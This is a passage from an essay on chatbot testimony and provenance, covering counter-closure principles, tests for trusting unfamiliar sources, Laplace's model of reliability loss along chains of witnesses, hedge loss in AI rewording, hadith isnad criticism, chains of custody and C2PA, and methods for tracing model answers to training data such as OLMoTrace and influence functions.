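On the transmission view, speakers can pass on only what they know. Chatbots apparently know nothing, which suggests that readers must always trace their answers back to testimony. Baggio's *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems* examines the principle behind this argument. Counter-closure principles work in the opposite direction from closure principles, which go from knowledge of premises to knowledge of the conclusions people draw from them. Under a counter-closure principle, if someone has come to know something, they must already have known the premise they inferred it from, or the informant who told them must have known it.

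Baggio thinks they fail for reasoning as well as testimony. Someone whose watch reads 2:58 concludes that he isn't late for a seven o'clock meeting. The time is 2:57, so his premise is false, but he surely knows that he isn't late. Likewise, a reader could learn from a chatbot that the dolphin paper came out before the elephant paper, even if the chatbot got the dolphin paper's month wrong.

In discussing testimony, Baggio adds two cases to Lackey's example of Stella, a creationist teacher. Lilith, who privately denies that people are warming the climate, teaches her pupils the standard account from good sources. HealthBot-X is an imaginary diagnostic system with no beliefs. It suggests that a man whom doctors have failed to diagnose for five years has stiff-person syndrome, and it recommends an antibody test that confirms the diagnosis. Baggio argues that in each case people learn something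 from a source that doesn't know it.

An obvious objection is that these sources only pass on knowledge that comes from Lilith's books or from the antibody test. Baggio answers that the people who wrote the books might not have believed them either, and that the doctors would probably never have ordered the test without the system's suggestion. The second answer seems weak to me, or at least proves less than Baggio needs, because a good hint can lead to knowledge without supplying it, and these doctors did check. Lilith is the better case because her pupils have only her word. But like Stella, she had sound sources, so her case fits the weaker "first-link" principle, that only the first speaker in a chain has to know.

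The quick argument fails in any case, because it depends on the stronger principle. A chatbot's lack of knowledge is not in itself a reason to open the article.

Some AI answers don't originate in anyone's testimony. Baggio gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which produced structures nobody had worked out before. A user who tries to trace one of these predictions won't find a person who observed the structure and reported it, but she can check how well earlier predictions matched structures biologists had measured, which is how people judge an instrument.

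### Magnus's five tests

Readers can judge an unfamiliar source without deciding what kind of source it is. Magnus examines five ways of doing this and argues that chatbots undermine each one, while allowing that there may be others and that readers can combine them. Magnus submitted the paper in November 2023 and revised it in 2024. Its main worked example used ChatGPT 3.5 answering from memory, and some of the paper's points have held up better than others.

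The first test is authority, since we believe an established source more readily than a shady one. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be an authority because it has no concern for truth. It models what people write, and models the rest of the world only through that writing. A model trained on everything people say about chess might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or offer an anecdote about Bobby Fischer. Magnus adds that citing a source properly means looking it up in a database, which ChatGPT had not done when it invented court cases. Current systems with search do look sources up, so this objection no longer applies to them. Developers also now train models on problems whose answers software can check, so "indifferent to truth" is a poor description of the training, if not necessarily of the model. A reader with a link can also judge the journal's authority instead of the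 chatbot's, but this helps only if the journal supports the answer, which a link doesn't guarantee.

The second test is whether the style is plausible. People who write like physicists usually know some physics, because it is hard to learn the language without learning some of the subject. This doesn't hold for chatbots, because training on expert prose gives them the style whether or not the content is right. That is as true now as it was in 2023. The dolphin and elephant answers read alike, and links have become part of the style, so an answer can look researched before anyone has opened them.

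Readers can also ask whether the content is plausible. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label that appears in only a handful of papers, it said the name honoured William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Readers need no expertise to see that two of those names don't match. Magnus thinks this test can only count against a chatbot's answer, because the output doesn't distinguish guesses from assertions. That now looks too strong, since researchers study models' statements of uncertainty and try to improve them. But the test has probably also become less useful for catching errors, because as models make fewer absurd mistakes, more of those that remain sound reasonable, as "elephants" does.

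Magnus describes calibration as testing a source on what one already knows and then trusting it a little further. This works with most human experts, because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ended exactly where the reader's did. It can fail with ChatGPT, which gave a fairly good account of the argument from inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science. Asked next how the argument related to the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, it produced several confident and often terrible paragraphs, although its reply when asked about the thesis on its own had been that it knew nothing of it. The coincidence may not be very unlikely with a model, because readers' knowledge and models' answers both tend to be best on topics many people have written about, and so may become unreliable at about the same place. Search helps with obscure topics if a good page exists and the system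 finds it.

The last test is sampling, or consulting several sources. Magnus says that asking the same chatbot repeatedly helps the reader little, and wonders why anyone who also consults traditional sources would bother with the chatbot. Agreement between runs is indeed weak evidence, though disagreement is a reason to doubt the answer. The second complaint is much weaker now, because a chatbot that searches can help the reader find the traditional source quickly.

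### Whether a good track record can replace tracing

A parent who reads 38.2 on a thermometer doesn't trace the number to a person. Sanford Goldberg, whom Freiman and Miller quote, says that her reliance is only as good as her grounds for it, such as the thermometer's record or her reasons for trusting the manufacturer. If those grounds are good, nobody would call her careless. So if a chatbot were right as often as a good thermometer on the kind of question a reader asks, I don't see why the reader would have to trace its answer before believing it. Petruzella makes the related point that we trust factual answers in general because we can check them against the facts, although nobody has followed the path from the evidence through the training text in any detail.

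Magnus would reply that no such figure exists. Accuracy differs between chatbots, changes when a company updates its model, and depends on the topic and the wording of the question. When a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, it may have improved generally, or the company may have fixed only that answer.

The reply is a strong objection to relying on a single overall score. Suppose a chatbot gets 98 per cent of short factual questions right. If nine tenths of them are common questions, on which it scores 99.5 per cent, then it scores 84.5 per cent on the rest. A reader with an unusual question about mirror tests would then face about a 15 per cent chance of error, rather than the 2 per cent implied by the overall score.

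But testers can measure this variation more finely by reporting results for a named version, by topic, with each question worded in several ways. Ordinary instruments vary too. Freiman and Miller describe how early water and mercury thermometers agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but gave different readings in the same lukewarm bath. Over generations, scientists adjusted thermometers against one another, using theory to work out where the discrepancies came from. Two chatbots that both do well on a standard test may likewise disagree about a reader's question, and finding out takes more testing on questions the standard test doesn't cover.

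Thermometers and chatbots make different kinds of errors, though. A good thermometer is usually wrong by a fraction of a degree, and the parent still knows that her child has a fever, much as the man with the inaccurate watch knows that he isn't late. A chatbot that is wrong about the animal isn't close to the right answer. So even a very good record supports a chatbot's answer less well when the reader would act on it in a way she couldn't undo.

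Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's output can justify a belief only if a person vouches for it. They borrow Robert Brandom's example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" at red things. Someone who has watched the parrot can infer that something red is nearby, but she, not the parrot, is to blame if the inference is wrong. They allow that the person vouching needn't understand how the machine works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has seen it work reliably.

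For a chatbot, this means the reader can leave the tracing to a tester and take the tester's word for the result. Yazan and colleagues, for example, had to settle which study came first before they could score "dolphins" as correct. The tester only has to trace a sample of answers, which takes far less work than having every reader trace their own. But the tester has to repeat the test when the model changes and, if the chatbot uses retrieval, as the web changes, just as the keepers of the standard kilogram had to keep cleaning it. If everyone stopped opening the articles because the last results were good, nobody would find out when the answers got worse.

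## What a chain of custody must record, and how reliability falls along it

A chatbot that answers "bottlenose dolphins" is often the last of several sources to pass the claim along. Reiss and Marino wrote a journal article, a newspaper reporter wrote about the article, someone else might write a web page based on the newspaper story, and the chatbot might generate its answer from that page. Any of them could get the animal wrong. Suppose each gets such details right 95 times in 100. To know how far to trust the answer, a reader has to work out how reliable it is after four links.

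### Laplace's urn

Two centuries ago, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how reliability falls along a chain of testimony in a simple case. His solution appears in *On the Probability of Testimonies*, a chapter of his *Théorie analytique des probabilités*. Someone draws one ticket from an urn that holds n numbered tickets. A witness to the draw tells a second person which number came out, the second tells a third, and so on. Each person has a veracity p, the probability that they truthfully pass on what they saw or heard. Otherwise they name one of the other n − 1 numbers, each equally likely. Laplace had liars in mind, but an honest mistake has the same effect on the number.

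Let y(r) be the probability that the r-th person in the chain announces the number that was really drawn. For the first witness this is just p(1). When another person joins the chain, the announcement can be right in two ways:

1. The previous person had the right number and the new one repeats it, which has probability p(r+1) · y(r).
2. The previous person had a wrong number, and the new one changes it and happens to hit the right one, which has probability (1 − p(r+1)) · (1 − y(r)) / (n − 1).

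Adding the two gives Laplace's equation:

y(r+1) = p(r+1) · y(r) + (1 − p(r+1)) · (1 − y(r)) / (n − 1)

It is easier to see what this does after subtracting 1/n from both sides and rearranging:

y(r+1) − 1/n = (y(r) − 1/n) · (n · p(r+1) − 1) / (n − 1)

Someone who had heard no testimony would have a 1/n chance of guessing the number, so y(r) − 1/n is what the testimony has added to that chance. Each new person multiplies this gain by (np − 1)/(n − 1), which is less than one unless p is 1. With two possible answers the multiplier is 2p − 1, or 0.9 when p is 0.95. With a very large number of possible answers the multiplier is nearly p, and y is nearly the product of everyone's veracities.

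| Links in the chain, each at 0.95 | Two possible answers | Very many possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| 3 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| 4 | 0.828 | 0.815 |
| 10 | 0.674 | 0.599 |

After four links, the answer is right with a probability of about 0.83 or 0.81. The probability is slightly higher with two possible answers because a second mistake can undo the first. As the chain gets longer, y approaches 1/n, at which point the last person's report is no better than a guess.

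A reader who opens the journal article brings the probability back to 0.95, because she now depends on one link and the other three no longer affect the result. She doesn't have to find out who they were or how careful they were. (She could misread the article herself, which would add a small link of her own.)

Exact copying also prevents the loss. A link with p = 1 multiplies reliability by one, so the hundredth perfect copy is as reliable as the first. In the more popular *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace says printing greatly slows the decay but does not stop it. In the same chapter, he dismisses the mathematician John Craig's calculation that the evidence for Christianity would stop being probable 1,454 years after Craig wrote.

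### When two sources agree

Laplace also considers two people who both saw the draw. If they can't confer, the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand, and each witness tells the truth with probability p, then the probability that they are right when they agree is p² / (p² + (1 − p)²). When p is 0.95, this is about 0.997. In 10,000 cases, both would be right 9,025 times and both wrong 25 times.

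If the two copied one source exactly, the probability stays at 0.95. If each copyist is only 95 per cent accurate, one copyist's answer is right with probability 0.905. If two agree, the probability rises to about 0.948, but no number of further copyists could raise it above 0.95. Their agreement is evidence that they copied carefully, which has no bearing on whether the source was right.

Separate chains provide much stronger evidence. With even prior odds, an answer reached by two unconnected four-link chains has a probability of about 0.96 of being true, slightly higher than an answer from a single first report. But Laplace warns that agreement is much weaker evidence if witnesses who want to deceive have been able to hear one another.

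### What the model leaves out

The formula treats all wrong numbers as equally likely mistakes, but real mistakes cluster. Laplace knew this. He noted that people more easily confuse tickets that look alike and that a liar may have a motive for choosing one number over another, but he thought it would be very difficult to include all such considerations in a formula. *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* works through one case. A witness who is truthful nine times in ten reports that number 79 was drawn from an urn of a thousand, and the probability that it was is 0.9. But if the witness has bet on 79, and so would name it in one lie out of nine instead of one in 999, the probability falls to 0.075.

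Fame may affect wrong answers about mirror tests much as the bet affects wrong reports of number 79. A source that is right 95 per cent of the time overall deserves less trust than that when it gives an answer most people half remember, and somewhat more when it gives an obscure one, since hardly anyone gives an obscure answer by mistake.

Links can also share a cause of error without copying each other. Suppose two websites each get 50 questions wrong out of 1,000, and on 30 of those both give the same wrong answer because they relied on the same famous study. They are both right on 930 questions, so when they agree they are right about 97 per cent of the time. That is still better than the 95 per cent for one site alone, but the chance of error is about eleven times what it would be if the sites were independent.

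AI writing may make such shared causes more common. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) describes a loop in which a model summarises the available reports, someone publishes the summary as an article, and another model uses that article as a source. After such a loop, three articles that agree may all derive from one report. In the paper's simulations of small communities of AI writers, reusing published articles increased the number of complete false claims but reduced outright endorsement of them. The effects varied between facts and models.

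Another assumption is that every ticket was equally likely to begin with. If an urn holds 999 black balls and one white, and a witness who is right nine times in ten says the white one came out, the probability that it did is below 1 per cent. In *A Model of Extraordinary Claims*, the economist Robin Hanson considers someone who receives a noisy signal about the size of a coming disaster and reports it with random error and perhaps exaggeration to get attention. A sensible listener discounts the report for the exaggeration, and also because very large disasters are rare, which makes a very large figure from a noisy reporter more likely to be noise.

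Hanson extended the model to chains in a working paper of March 2007, *When Do Extraordinary Claims Give Extraordinary Evidence?*, and found that noise grows exponentially with the length of the chain. In one example, someone receives a signal of a disaster big enough to kill everyone, accurate to within about a factor of ten. Seven people then relay it, each adding 10 per cent to the spread. The spread nearly doubles, and at the end of the chain a rational listener's median estimate is about one death. Laplace's chain also loses information gradually, but Hanson's result shows how little added noise can make a rational listener discount a warning that was already improbable. Hanson suggests, among other remedies, that only the first few people adapt the message, and that everyone after them quote it and name the person who made the estimate. In Laplace's terms, the later links would then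 be nearly perfect copies.

### What gets lost first

Laplace's witnesses pass on only a number. People's claims usually come with some indication of how far to trust them, such as "one small trial found" or "probably", and these qualifiers are lost or distorted more than the claims themselves as they pass from person to person.

Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, had participants listen to a one-minute economic forecast and record a voice message passing it on. Other participants then heard either the original or the retelling. The researchers varied whether the forecast predicted a rise or a fall, and whether its speaker sounded reliable. One retelling removed about 34 per cent of the prediction's effect on listeners' beliefs and 91 per cent of the effect of its reliability. When asked, the participants who retold the forecast could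 still report how reliable it was, and on average they thought this as important as the prediction, but it didn't come to mind while they were talking. When the researchers put a reminder on the recording screen to pass on both, the gap between the two losses disappeared.

Language models lose this information too. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed an invented 195-word news story about library renovations through chains of 100 relays of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. On average, about nine of 26 details survived. The town's name survived every time, but half the hedges were gone after one step and most quotations after a few. In a separate test, ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, ended up at nearly the same moderate level of confidence. People found relayed texts more credible than the originals but remembered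 fewer facts from them. The researchers had told the model to share "the important parts", which encourages cutting, and few real claims pass through 100 models. But losing half the hedges in one step would matter in a chain of any length.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models, mostly small ones, to reword single sentences from science papers and radiology reports, without asking for shorter versions. Most models made a sentence more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made it less certain. With the radiology sentences, Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 model raised the certainty of 20 per cent after one rewording and 40 per cent after five. These results and Ghafouri and Ferrara's finding that confident texts became less confident could both reflect a pull towards moderate confidence, which would mostly raise the certainty of sentences by scientists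 and radiologists, who hedge a lot. Telling the models to preserve certainty reduced the distortion but didn't remove it. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) likewise found that tighter prompts and a lower temperature limit the damage over repeated rewriting.

A link in the chain can pass on the right answer every time and still leave the reader more confident than she should be. A custody record that recorded only whether the answer was passed on correctly would not show this overconfidence.

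### Hadith criticism

Some of the oldest systems for tracking what happens along a chain deal with speech. Hadith are reports of what Muhammad said and did. By the time scholars compiled the major collections, they could no longer question a witness, so a report came with an isnad, a list of the people who had passed it on.

Yaqeen Institute's *Authenticating Hadith and the History of Hadith Criticism* (2021) compares hadith critics to a newspaper editor who asks who a reporter's source is and whether anyone corroborates the story. Critics judged whether each transmitter was upright and, in the paper's words, "much more importantly", whether they were accurate. They established accuracy by going through everything the person had passed on. One transmitter, Abu Isma, reported sayings from a well-known teacher that none of the teacher's other students had passed on. When asked why, he admitted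 inventing them to draw people back to the Qur'an.

SeekersGuidance's *What Is an Authentic Hadith (Al-Hadith Al-Sahih)?* quotes the medieval scholar Ibn Hajar, who defines an authentic hadith as one with a continuous chain of reliable and precise transmitters and no irregularity or significant defect. A hadith whose transmitters were slightly less precise can still count as authentic if it has several chains. This fits Laplace's result about parallel chains, provided the chains are separate.

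Because the isnad carried so much authority, people forged it, arguably more often than they forged the sayings themselves. Critics accused the theologian Amr ibn Ubayd of taking a saying they accepted as authentic and attributing it to a chain through his own teacher, who hadn't transmitted it. The chain therefore needs checking as well as the saying. Ibn Uyayna, by contrast, passed on a list of four misfortunes from which the Prophet sought refuge, but warned that the original had three and that he no longer knew which one he had added. These are the judgements of Muslim scholars, and modern Western historians use other methods, but Ibn Uyayna's warning is still a good example of how to record a change honestly even when one can't undo it.

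### Exhibits, archives and software

Courts use the phrase "chain of custody" mainly for objects. When police seize a knife, an officer bags and labels it, and everyone who handles it afterwards signs a log with the date and the reason. At trial, the prosecution uses this log to show that the knife in court is the one from the scene and that nobody has tampered with it. In US federal courts, a gap in the log usually affects how much weight the exhibit gets, not whether the jury sees it.

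Courts treat relayed statements more strictly. If a police report quotes a neighbour who was quoting the victim, a lawyer who wants to use it to prove what happened generally has to justify admitting each layer separately. The difference makes sense because a statement can change each time someone repeats it, while a knife in a sealed bag stays the same however many people sign for it. Archivists have long wanted something like the log for documents. Talisman's *Where Provenance Ends, Knowledge Decays* quotes the English archivist Hilary Jenkinson, who in 1922 called for "an unblemished line of responsible custodians". A perfect log shows only that the object is genuine, not that the knife killed anyone or that a document's author was telling the truth.

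Computer scientists have a general vocabulary for such records. *PROV-DM*, a World Wide Web Consortium recommendation, describes provenance in terms of entities (such as documents), activities, agents and the relations between them. Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, defines an agent as something that is responsible for an activity or for the existence of an entity. In the dolphin example, the answer "was generated by" an activity that "used" a web page, and the page "was derived from" a newspaper report that "was attributed to" a journalist. According to the documentation of prov, a software library for writing these records, a derivation can be a revision, a quotation or a link to a primary source. The distinction matters because a revision may change wording that a quotation should preserve.

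PROV is especially good for finding shared sources. If two web pages both derive from the same press release, software can follow their arrows back to it without anyone reading the pages. But PROV doesn't prevent someone from recording a false history.

Signed content credentials address part of that problem. *Content Credentials* (2026), a specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), describes records attached to photos, videos and other files. A record contains assertions, for example about which device took a photo and how someone edited it. Software combines these into a claim, signs the claim cryptographically and binds the assertions, claim and signature into a unit called a manifest. After a significant change, the software adds a new manifest to the old ones, and if it removes an assertion, it records the removal in the new manifest. Because signing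 takes work, C2PA recommends creating manifests as infrequently as possible, so not every small edit gets its own.

A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. According to C2PA, trust decisions rest on the signer's identity. A reader who trusts a newspaper can therefore confirm that a photo came from it, but the signature will be just as valid if the photographer staged the scene.

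### Five conditions for an AI answer

From these systems one can extract what a complete record behind an AI answer would contain:

1. It names every link, including the model and any page written by another model.
2. It records what each link changed, including hedges and attributions that it dropped.
3. It shows when apparently separate sources depend on the same one.
4. It leads back to an original source who was placed to know, by observation, measurement or official role.
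5. The reader can open it, and can open the original report as well.

Few answers come close to meeting all five, but a reader doesn't need all five in order to be justified in believing one.

The original source matters even if nobody records it. On the views that require a sound chain, a reader can't know what the dolphins did unless somebody was in a position to observe it. A reductionist would instead accept good evidence that the chatbot is reliable.

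The reader doesn't always need to be able to open the record either. If the chatbot has been reliable in the past, she can rely on that instead, unless she has a doubt that nothing else resolves. Even then, she can usually stop at the 2001 article without going back to the tapes from the aquarium.

Whether she needs to see shared sources depends on how she reasons. If she relies on one good source, it doesn't matter whether ten others copied it. But if she believes the answer because three websites agree, she needs some reason to think they are independent. Without one, she should treat their agreement as little better than a single report. A record of shared sources would be the most direct way to check, though different methods or separate data, like those of the German dolphin study, also suggest independence.

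The names of the links and the record of changes are mostly helpful rather than essential. If a user can read the first report, the links in between no longer matter, as Laplace's formula shows. They matter more when the original is lost, behind a paywall or in a language she can't read. She is then in roughly the position of the hadith critics, and needs another reason to think the links relayed the report accurately. Knowing who they were and how accurate they usually are would give her one, as would a tester's figure for how often the whole chain gets such questions right.

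A test of right and wrong answers wouldn't detect missing hedges. A reader who never hears of Gallup's doubt about the dolphin results isn't at fault for believing them, but she will probably be too confident. Graeber and colleagues' reminder suggests an easy remedy, which is to give the record a separate field for how sure the source was, so that whoever passes the claim on has to fill it in.

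## Tracing answers the model gives from memory

If a reader turns off web search and the chatbot still answers "bottlenose dolphins", the answer comes with no custody record, not even a doubtful link. Something in the training data presumably led to the answer, and researchers look for it in three main ways. They search the training data for the answer's wording, estimate which documents affected the answer, or train the model in advance to name its sources.

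### Why the weights don't name anyone

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the tokens that actually came next. The gradient measures how a small change to each weight would raise or lower the loss, and each training step uses it to move all the weights slightly. Every new batch of text moves the same weights again, so by the end each weight is the sum of tiny changes from an enormous number of texts. Nobody can work back from that sum to the separate contributions, just as a bank balance doesn't show who paid in what.

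The model learns to predict an author's name like any other tokens, so it will connect the name with a claim only if the training texts do so often enough, as they probably do for Gallup and the mirror test. A developer could log which document the model was trained on at each step. The log would prove that the 2001 dolphin article was in the training data, but not that it affected today's answer.

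### Matching the wording

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system that looks for an answer's own words in the training data. It works on Olmo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes everything it trains them on. For the largest Olmo model at the time, that was 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The system takes five steps:

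1. It finds the longest runs of whole words in the answer that occur verbatim in the training data, without crossing the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the runs made up of the least common tokens, up to a number equal to 5 per cent of the answer's length in tokens.
3. It fetches up to ten documents containing each run, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges runs that overlap, and passages that come from the same document.
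5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a long-established search formula that scores a text by the words it shares with a query, here the question and answer together.

Tracing is fast because an index sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so software can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. In a test on 98 conversations, tracing took 4.46 seconds on average. The top document scored 1.82 for relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, with GPT-4o as the judge.

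The method suits long, distinctive wording better than short answers. From a 30-token answer about dolphins, the system would keep only two runs of words. If one was just "bottlenose dolphins", it would pick ten random documents containing that phrase, and most would probably have nothing to do with mirrors.

It also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables and found that it no longer ranked the true source first for passages longer than about 15 tokens. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used it on moral questions and found matches mostly in the reasoning around a judgement, not in the judgement itself. A highlighted match can also mislead, because the tool merges overlapping runs of text, and the merged run may not occur anywhere in the training data even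 if each part does. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes a newer tool, SimpleTrace, that merges runs only if the merged run also occurs in the training data.

Sophie Lebrecht, one of the system's developers, said in The AI Economy's *Meet OLMoTrace* that the system shows "what is the source of that model's response". But in the paper she co-wrote, Liu and colleagues warn readers not to take the retrieved documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence or citations for it. They are right, since a model can produce a common sentence without having learned it from any particular page that contains it.

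### Estimating influence

Influence functions are an attempt to get at causes. They come from statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. The question is how much worse the model would predict its answer if one document had been missing from the training data. To find out directly, a developer would have to retrain the model once for every document, which nobody can afford. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model instead:

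influence of document z on answer q = ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here L is the loss, ∇L(z) is its gradient for the document, and ∇L(q) is its gradient for the answer. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives of the average training loss. Roughly, it measures how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Dividing the influence by the number of training documents gives the estimated rise in the answer's loss if the document were left out of training.

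As an example, let a model have a single weight, let its training data be 100 numbers that average 3, and let the loss on a number be half its squared distance from the weight. Training then sets the weight to 3, and H is 1. The gradient is 3 − 6 = −3 for a training example of 6 and 3 − 7 = −4 for a test example of 7. Their product divided by 100 is 0.12, which is the estimate of how much the loss on 7 would rise without the 6. Removing the 6 lowers the average to about 2.97 and raises the loss on 7 from 8 to about 8.12, very close to the estimate.

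A language model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 64 quintillion entries, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. GradSim compares gradients without it. TrackStar compresses the gradients and uses the correlations among them in place of the Hessian. K-FAC approximates the Hessian layer by layer as a product of smaller matrices.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss. Developers rarely train that long, and the usual fixes change what the formula measures. Even an exact calculation may score each page near zero when many pages say the same thing. If hundreds of pages report that dolphins came first, the model learned the answer from all of them together, but removing any one makes almost no difference.

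Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran TrackStar, a gradient-based tracing method, on a model with 8 billion weights and all 365 million passages of its training data. The compressed gradients alone took up 87 terabytes. For 51.5 per cent of the facts they tested, at least one of TrackStar's ten top-ranked passages stated the fact. The figure was 84.5 per cent for BM25, a keyword-search method that doesn't use the model.

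They then trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured how much more probable the fact became. TrackStar's passages raised the probability about two and a half times as much as BM25's. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences known to state the fact had little more than half the effect of TrackStar's choices. So the texts that push a model towards a fact are often not the ones that state it. For example, the model correctly gave "Addis Ababa" when completing a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died, but the top-ranked passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California, whose first name was apparently enough to suggest Ethiopia.

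*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tests influence functions on facts whose source in the training data is known. The researchers trained small models with and without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one half. They kept the facts that only the full model had learned, so influence functions should point to the removed sentences. At best, 26 per cent of the top ten results mentioned both halves for a model trained on Wikipedia, and 35 per cent for one trained on a mixed collection. With the K-FAC approximation on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top ten mentioned only one half.

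The researchers also found that the full Wikipedia model got 20.5 per cent of the facts right in all three wordings they tried, while the model without the supporting sentences still got 17.3 per cent. The filter probably missed some statements of the facts. But the researchers also cite earlier evidence that models get facts right by guessing from related ones, in which case there may be no document stating the answer for a user to find.

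Recent work has mostly reduced the computing resources needed to estimate influence. *LoRIF* (2026) cuts gradient storage by a factor of 2.3 to 20 compared with an earlier method, and includes tests on a 70-billion-weight model. *dattri-LLM* (2026) was speed-tested on models of up to 110 billion weights, but each run covered only about 260,000 training tokens (512 sequences of 512 tokens). Checking the estimates also takes a lot of computation. The retraining for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

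In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) try to trace a model's answer to its training texts. They train the model slightly towards and away from the answer, then check which training texts it predicts better or worse. They report better results than earlier methods but say the general problem remains open.

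### Training a model to name its source

Developers could also attach a label to every document and train the model to produce the right label with its answer. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried this with 100,000 documents containing facts about invented people. They first trained the model on all the documents with their labels. They then trained it to answer questions and give the label, using only half of the documents, and tested it on the other half.

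Placing the label once at the end of a document worked badly, apparently because the model connected it with the whole text rather than with each fact. When the researchers repeated the label after every sentence, the model answered 88.8 per cent of questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3 per cent of its correct answers. Repeating the label made the training text about 80 per cent longer and the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary prose.

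Real documents are harder. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used titles as labels and compared two ways of teaching them to a 7-billion-weight model. The simple method put the title after each chunk of text. The other, called active indexing, also had another model write questions and answers that restated the facts in different ways and linked them to titles. This added about seven times as much text as the original documents contained. The table gives the percentage of citations that supported the claim or, in the last two rows, matched the known source.

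| Source of the facts | Title after the text | Active indexing | GPT-4.1, without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1 | 30.9 | 23.0 |
| Web pages | 8.9 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| Scientific papers | 2.4 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
| Newly invented documents | 2.4 | 24.4 | not tested |

GPT-4.1 answered far more of the questions correctly than the small model but couldn't name sources outside Wikipedia. It could also make up titles, whereas the small model could only choose real ones. Wikipedia is easier because the title is often the answer. A model that has just generated "bottlenose dolphins" can cite the article "Bottlenose dolphin" without being able to trace where it learned about the mirror. Huang and colleagues checked for such guessing in a separate test on the invented documents, and the model still got about 40 per cent right when the title was little help.

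A correct title doesn't prove that the model learned the fact from that document. Khalifa and colleagues put each invented fact in only one document, so the model almost certainly learned it there. But the model Huang and colleagues started from had probably already read much of Wikipedia and many scientific papers, so it could have learned a fact then and the matching title later. *DebugLM* (2026) trains a model to name only the dataset an answer came from. That may help a developer find bad data, but a reader would still have to find the page within the dataset.

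### Four pages about dolphins

Suppose the training data contains four relevant pages. A quiz site has the sentence "Bottlenose dolphins were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror". An aquarium's page describes the species at length but never mentions mirrors. The other two are the Deseret News report and Reiss and Marino's article.

If the model generates the quiz site's sentence, text matching will find the quiz site, whether or not the model learned anything from it. An influence estimate might point to the aquarium's page, because it makes "dolphins" more probable after "bottlenose". A source-aware model might name that page too, because the page's title resembles the answer. None of these methods is sure to find the article.

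If the developer deleted the article and retrained the model, the model would still learn the answer from the newspaper and the quiz site, so the article's measured influence could be close to zero. But if Reiss and Marino had never gone to the aquarium, the other two pages would have had nothing to report. Influence functions measure how much the model's answer depends on a file in the training data. They don't show whose observation the file relies on, which a reader needs to know to trace testimony.

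The model might also have picked dolphins because so many texts call them intelligent. The answer would still be true, and the article might be in the training data, but no chain would connect the article to the answer. On the views that require a sound chain, the reader wouldn't know that dolphins were first. She could come to know it by finding the article herself, because her belief would then rest on the article, however the model came by its answer. She needs a page that states the claim, and Chang and colleagues' figures suggest that an ordinary search formula finds one more often than an influence estimate does. Influence matters more to a developer who wants to know why the model generates "elephants".

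### When the training data is secret

Outsiders can't run any of these methods on most of the chatbots people use. Text matching requires the training data, influence functions require the weights as well, and source-aware training has to happen before release. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) studied mainly the Olmo and Llama families because the data behind GPT-4, Claude and Gemini is not available.

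A company could run the tracing itself, since Liu and colleagues' software would work for any developer with the full training data. According to The AI Economy, Lebrecht thinks developers could use it without revealing that data. But if the company showed no passages, readers would have to trust its result. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. That summary might show that a model learned from news sites, but not which article an answer drew on.

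Researchers can instead study open models. Willison notes in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (2025) that Ai2 releases the full training data and process, unlike most developers who publish their weights. Outsiders can use these to trace the model's behavior to its training data. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes two researchers using influence functions to find the source of a model's social reasoning. Their findings about Olmo may hold for other models in general, but they can't identify the source of a particular answer from ChatGPT. An ordinary user can at least search the web for a distinctive phrase from the answer. A hit shows that somebody published the phrase, though the model may never have seen that page.

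### The provenance problem

For scholars, a missing source also means missing credit. In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) imagine researchers who ask ChatGPT to help with a half-formed argument and get back an excellent paragraph. It closely follows an obscure paper in the training data, Smith (1975), but the researchers have never heard of Smith, so they don't cite her.

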